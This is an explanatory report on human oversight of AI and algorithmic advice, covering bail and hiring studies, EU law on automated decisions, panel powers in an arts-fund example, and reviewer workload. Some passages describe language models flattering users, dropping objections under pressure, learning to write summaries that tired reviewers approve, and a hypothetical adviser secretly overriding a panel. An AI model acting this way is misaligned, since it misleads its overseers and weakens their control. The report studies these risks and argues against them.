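In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), Angelova, Dobbie and Yang estimated that about 90 per cent of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it in bail decisions, while the other 10 per cent did better. Even if overrides make decisions worse on average, then, a few reviewers' overrides may improve them. The study measured accuracy by defendants' misconduct before trial, but a judge may also care about other outcomes, such as whether a defendant will lose a job in detention.

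Human review may also fail to prevent discrimination even when reviewers have full power to stop it. Researchers at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran an experiment with 1,400 hiring and banking professionals in Germany and Italy. They followed advice from a discriminatory AI as often as advice from a fair one. In later interviews, participants said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness. The decisions were simulated, but a real employer would probably put more pressure on staff to protect its interests.

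### What the law requires

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects. The right has several exceptions, such as explicit consent, but even then the person can usually ask for human intervention and contest the decision. Green objects that this puts the burden on people who have already suffered harm and may not know their rights.

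Guidance from European data-protection authorities says that human oversight must be more than "a token gesture", so a signature alone does not exempt a decision from Article 22. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score when deciding whether to offer a contract. Article 22 can therefore apply to a firm that supplies scores even if somebody else makes the final decision.

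The EU's AI Act has a separate rule for high-risk systems, which include many used in hiring, lending and public benefits. Under Article 14, developers must design these systems so that people can interpret their output, override it and stop the system. The design must also enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires organisations that use such systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. The EU has postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.

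Telling reviewers that a system can be wrong is a weak safeguard. The medical students who followed false drug warnings had been told that some would be wrong. Mitchell and colleagues also object that oversight rules list what overseers must do without addressing whether anyone could realistically do it for every decision. Neither Article 14 nor Article 22 expressly requires an organisation to show that its reviewers' overrides improve decisions.

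California adopted a law in September 2026 against firing decisions made only by AI. The effect of any such rule depends on how much a person must do before the decision no longer counts as the AI's alone. A manager who approves 60 recommended dismissals in an hour has one minute for each, which is hardly enough to read the employee's side.

### Advisory, veto and binding powers

An organisation can give its panel three kinds of power. An *advisory* panel gives an opinion that someone else may ignore. A panel with a *veto* can stop an action but cannot order a different one. A *binding* panel makes the decision.

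Suppose the adviser recommends accepting half of the 300 difficult proposals and refusing the other half, and is wrong about 40 per cent of each group. The panel is right 90 per cent of the time. If the panel has advisory power, a manager reads its opinion and follows it in a random half of the cases where the panel and the adviser disagree. If the panel has a veto, it reviews only the proposals the adviser recommends accepting.

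| Panel's power | Mistakes left | Cost of reviews | Total cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No panel | 120 | 0 | 28,800 |
| Advisory, followed half the time | 75 | 18,000 | 36,000 |
| Veto over acceptances | 75 | 9,000 | 27,000 |
| Binding | 30 | 18,000 | 25,200 |

The advisory panel makes the same judgements as the binding panel, but the fund wastes most of that work. The advisory panel would be worth its cost only if the manager followed it in more than five out of six disagreements. A manager who could tell when the panel was wrong would do better, and might even improve on a binding panel. In that case, the fund should find out what the manager knows that the panel does not.

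Even so, advisory power suits a question that an elected council should decide, such as whether to honour the former mayor. The council can make the advice matter by promising to publish its reasons whenever it goes against the panel. Panel members should know about this arrangement before they agree to serve, because people who think they are making the decision may feel cheated when the council overrules them.

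A veto is useful when a wrong action is worse than a missed opportunity. For instance, a panel could have the power to stop the fund from painting over the last mural by a dead artist. But a veto over acceptances cannot reverse the adviser's wrongful refusal of 60 good proposals. If the adviser tends to undervalue unfamiliar work, the panel will never see most of the cases in which it could help.

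Giving the panel binding power has the lowest total cost in this example and avoids the complaint that the fund consulted people only for show. But the panel's biases then take effect directly, so artists need a way to appeal, and the council needs to have delegated the decision openly. The fund could combine the three powers by giving the panel the final say on artistic quality, the hostel's residents a veto over images that demean them, and the council the final decision on the mayor.

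### When the adviser disagrees with the panel

Some of the panel's overrides will be mistakes, and the adviser may have evidence of them. But language models tend to give way to the people they are talking to. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which flattering models approved of users' behaviour more often than human judges did, and users still preferred and trusted those models. An adviser that drops its objection as soon as a panel member disagrees is no use as a check on the panel.

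If the adviser changes its recommendation to match the panel's verdict, the fund also loses the record it needs to work out later how many overrides were right. The fund should save the recommendation before the panel meets and keep it unchanged.

Training can make the problem worse. Mitchell and colleagues warn that if developers treat users' approval as a sign of success, a model may learn to write confident, simplified summaries that tired reviewers approve without much thought. They do not show that this has happened. Still, the fund should not let its supplier train the adviser on the panel's approvals without first checking that the panel thought carefully before giving them.

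An adviser that argued about every override would do more harm than good. On the difficult proposals, the panel is right in 108 of the 126 cases in which the two disagree, so persuading it to change its mind would usually produce a mistake. The adviser should object only when it has relevant information that the panel seems to have missed, such as a survey showing that the wall is damp. If they disagree about whether the mayor deserves a portrait and the adviser has no new facts, it should not object. When it does object, it can do so once, in writing. The panel can then confirm or change its decision, and the adviser should carry it out.

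Developers' published rules for their models take a similar position. Anthropic's constitution of January 2026 allows Claude to raise concerns, propose alternatives, ask for further authorisation or decline to take part, but not to resist through deception or sabotage. OpenAI's Model Spec allows a model to disagree politely while respecting the user's final decision. These documents describe how the companies want their models to behave, but they are not evidence that the models behave that way.

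The fund also has to decide who counts as the user. One member who tells the adviser to drop an objection may not speak for the other eight, so the adviser should treat only the panel's recorded vote as final. If the panel refuses a mural because of the artist's ethnicity, the adviser can decline to write the refusal letter and can report the case to an official the fund has named in advance. It should not secretly approve the mural, because a system that can override the panel could also do so for bad reasons.

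### How reviewers end up with the blame

Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a facial recognition match that Green calls clearly incorrect. The three companies behind the technology blamed the people who had used it. The police chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work", although he had said that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. The department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer.

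The officers could have investigated more carefully, so they share the blame. But they had not chosen the system, and no amount of care by them would have made it accurate. Green argues that human oversight lets an agency claim credit for an algorithm's successes and blame its staff for the failures. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) cites Madeleine Elish's term for a person in this position, the "moral crumple zone". A reviewer without real control absorbs the responsibility for a failure, as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash.

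The same thing could happen to a volunteer on the arts panel. Suppose the fund gives her four minutes per proposal and a summary that doesn't mention that a mural mocks a local religion. She approves the mural, the neighbours protest, and the council announces that "the panel reviewed the design". The supplier is responsible for the summary and the fund for the time limit. The volunteer is responsible only for what a careful person could have noticed in that time. The fund's records should therefore show what she saw, how long she had and which decisions she could change.

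Adding a second reviewer may not help. When Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to a hiring system, they found a risk that two people formally responsible for oversight would each leave it to the other.

If the fund asks members to justify only their overrides, a member can avoid blame by agreeing with the adviser. Allegheny County creates this kind of pressure by requiring a supervisor to approve some overrides, though staff there still overrode a third of the mandatory labels. Asking members for a short reason for every decision would remove this pressure.

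### Conditions for effective review

Two frameworks published in 2026, by Gaube and colleagues and by Mitchell and colleagues, largely agree about what reviewers need:

- **Information.** Reviewers can see the relevant evidence in time to act on it. In Allegheny County, staff could compare a score with the original records.
- **Competence.** They know the subject and the system's usual mistakes, and they keep their own skills in practice.
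- **Authority.** They can change or stop a decision, and the organisation has a practical way to carry out the change.
- **Time.** The workload leaves room for careful judgement, and reviewers take breaks or change tasks before they get tired.
- **Motivation.** The organisation does not reward fast approvals, and nobody reviews a decision from which they would benefit.
- **Checks on the review.** The organisation measures whether reviewers catch mistakes, and reviewers can report repeated problems to someone able to fix the system.

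The agreement between the two frameworks carries less weight because both draw on the same 2024 paper by Sterz and colleagues. Neither has been tested to see whether it improves decisions. Gaube and colleagues applied theirs to hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis, but only to see whether it was practical and helped people spot gaps in their plans. The field cases give the list some independent support. Staff in Allegheny County had information, experience and authority, and they caught some of the program's errors. The judges had plenty of authority, but that did not make their overrides accurate.

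Time may be the hardest condition to maintain as AI makes it easier to submit applications. Naito expresses the limit as

number of cases × time needed per case ≤ reviewers' available time

He shows that if the time needed for review grows by a steady percentage each year and the time available grows by a steady amount, reviewers eventually run out of time. Suppose the fund's panel can carefully review 450 proposals a year and now receives 300. If referrals grow by 30 per cent a year, the panel will reach its limit in about a year and a half. Doubling its capacity would gain only another 2.6 years. Halving the growth rate would nearly double the time it takes to reach the original limit.

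Naito has not fitted this model to data from real institutions, and he designed it for fields such as patent examination, where mistakes can do serious harm. However, he cites evidence that patent examiners with less time per application search less and approve more applications, including weaker ones. The arts fund could slow the growth by limiting how many proposals each artist may submit. If that is not enough, it could lower its threshold so that the adviser escalates fewer cases, and say publicly that software now decides the rest. That would be more honest than sending the panel 600 proposals and presenting its decisions as human review.

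The last item on the list requires more authority than a panel normally has. Gaube and colleagues distinguish oversight of individual decisions from oversight of the whole system. The panel can accept one fluorescent mural that the adviser recommended refusing, but the adviser will recommend refusing the next one unless somebody changes the rule it learned. The fund should name a person who must respond when the panel reports a pattern of mistakes, and who can suspend the adviser until the supplier corrects them.
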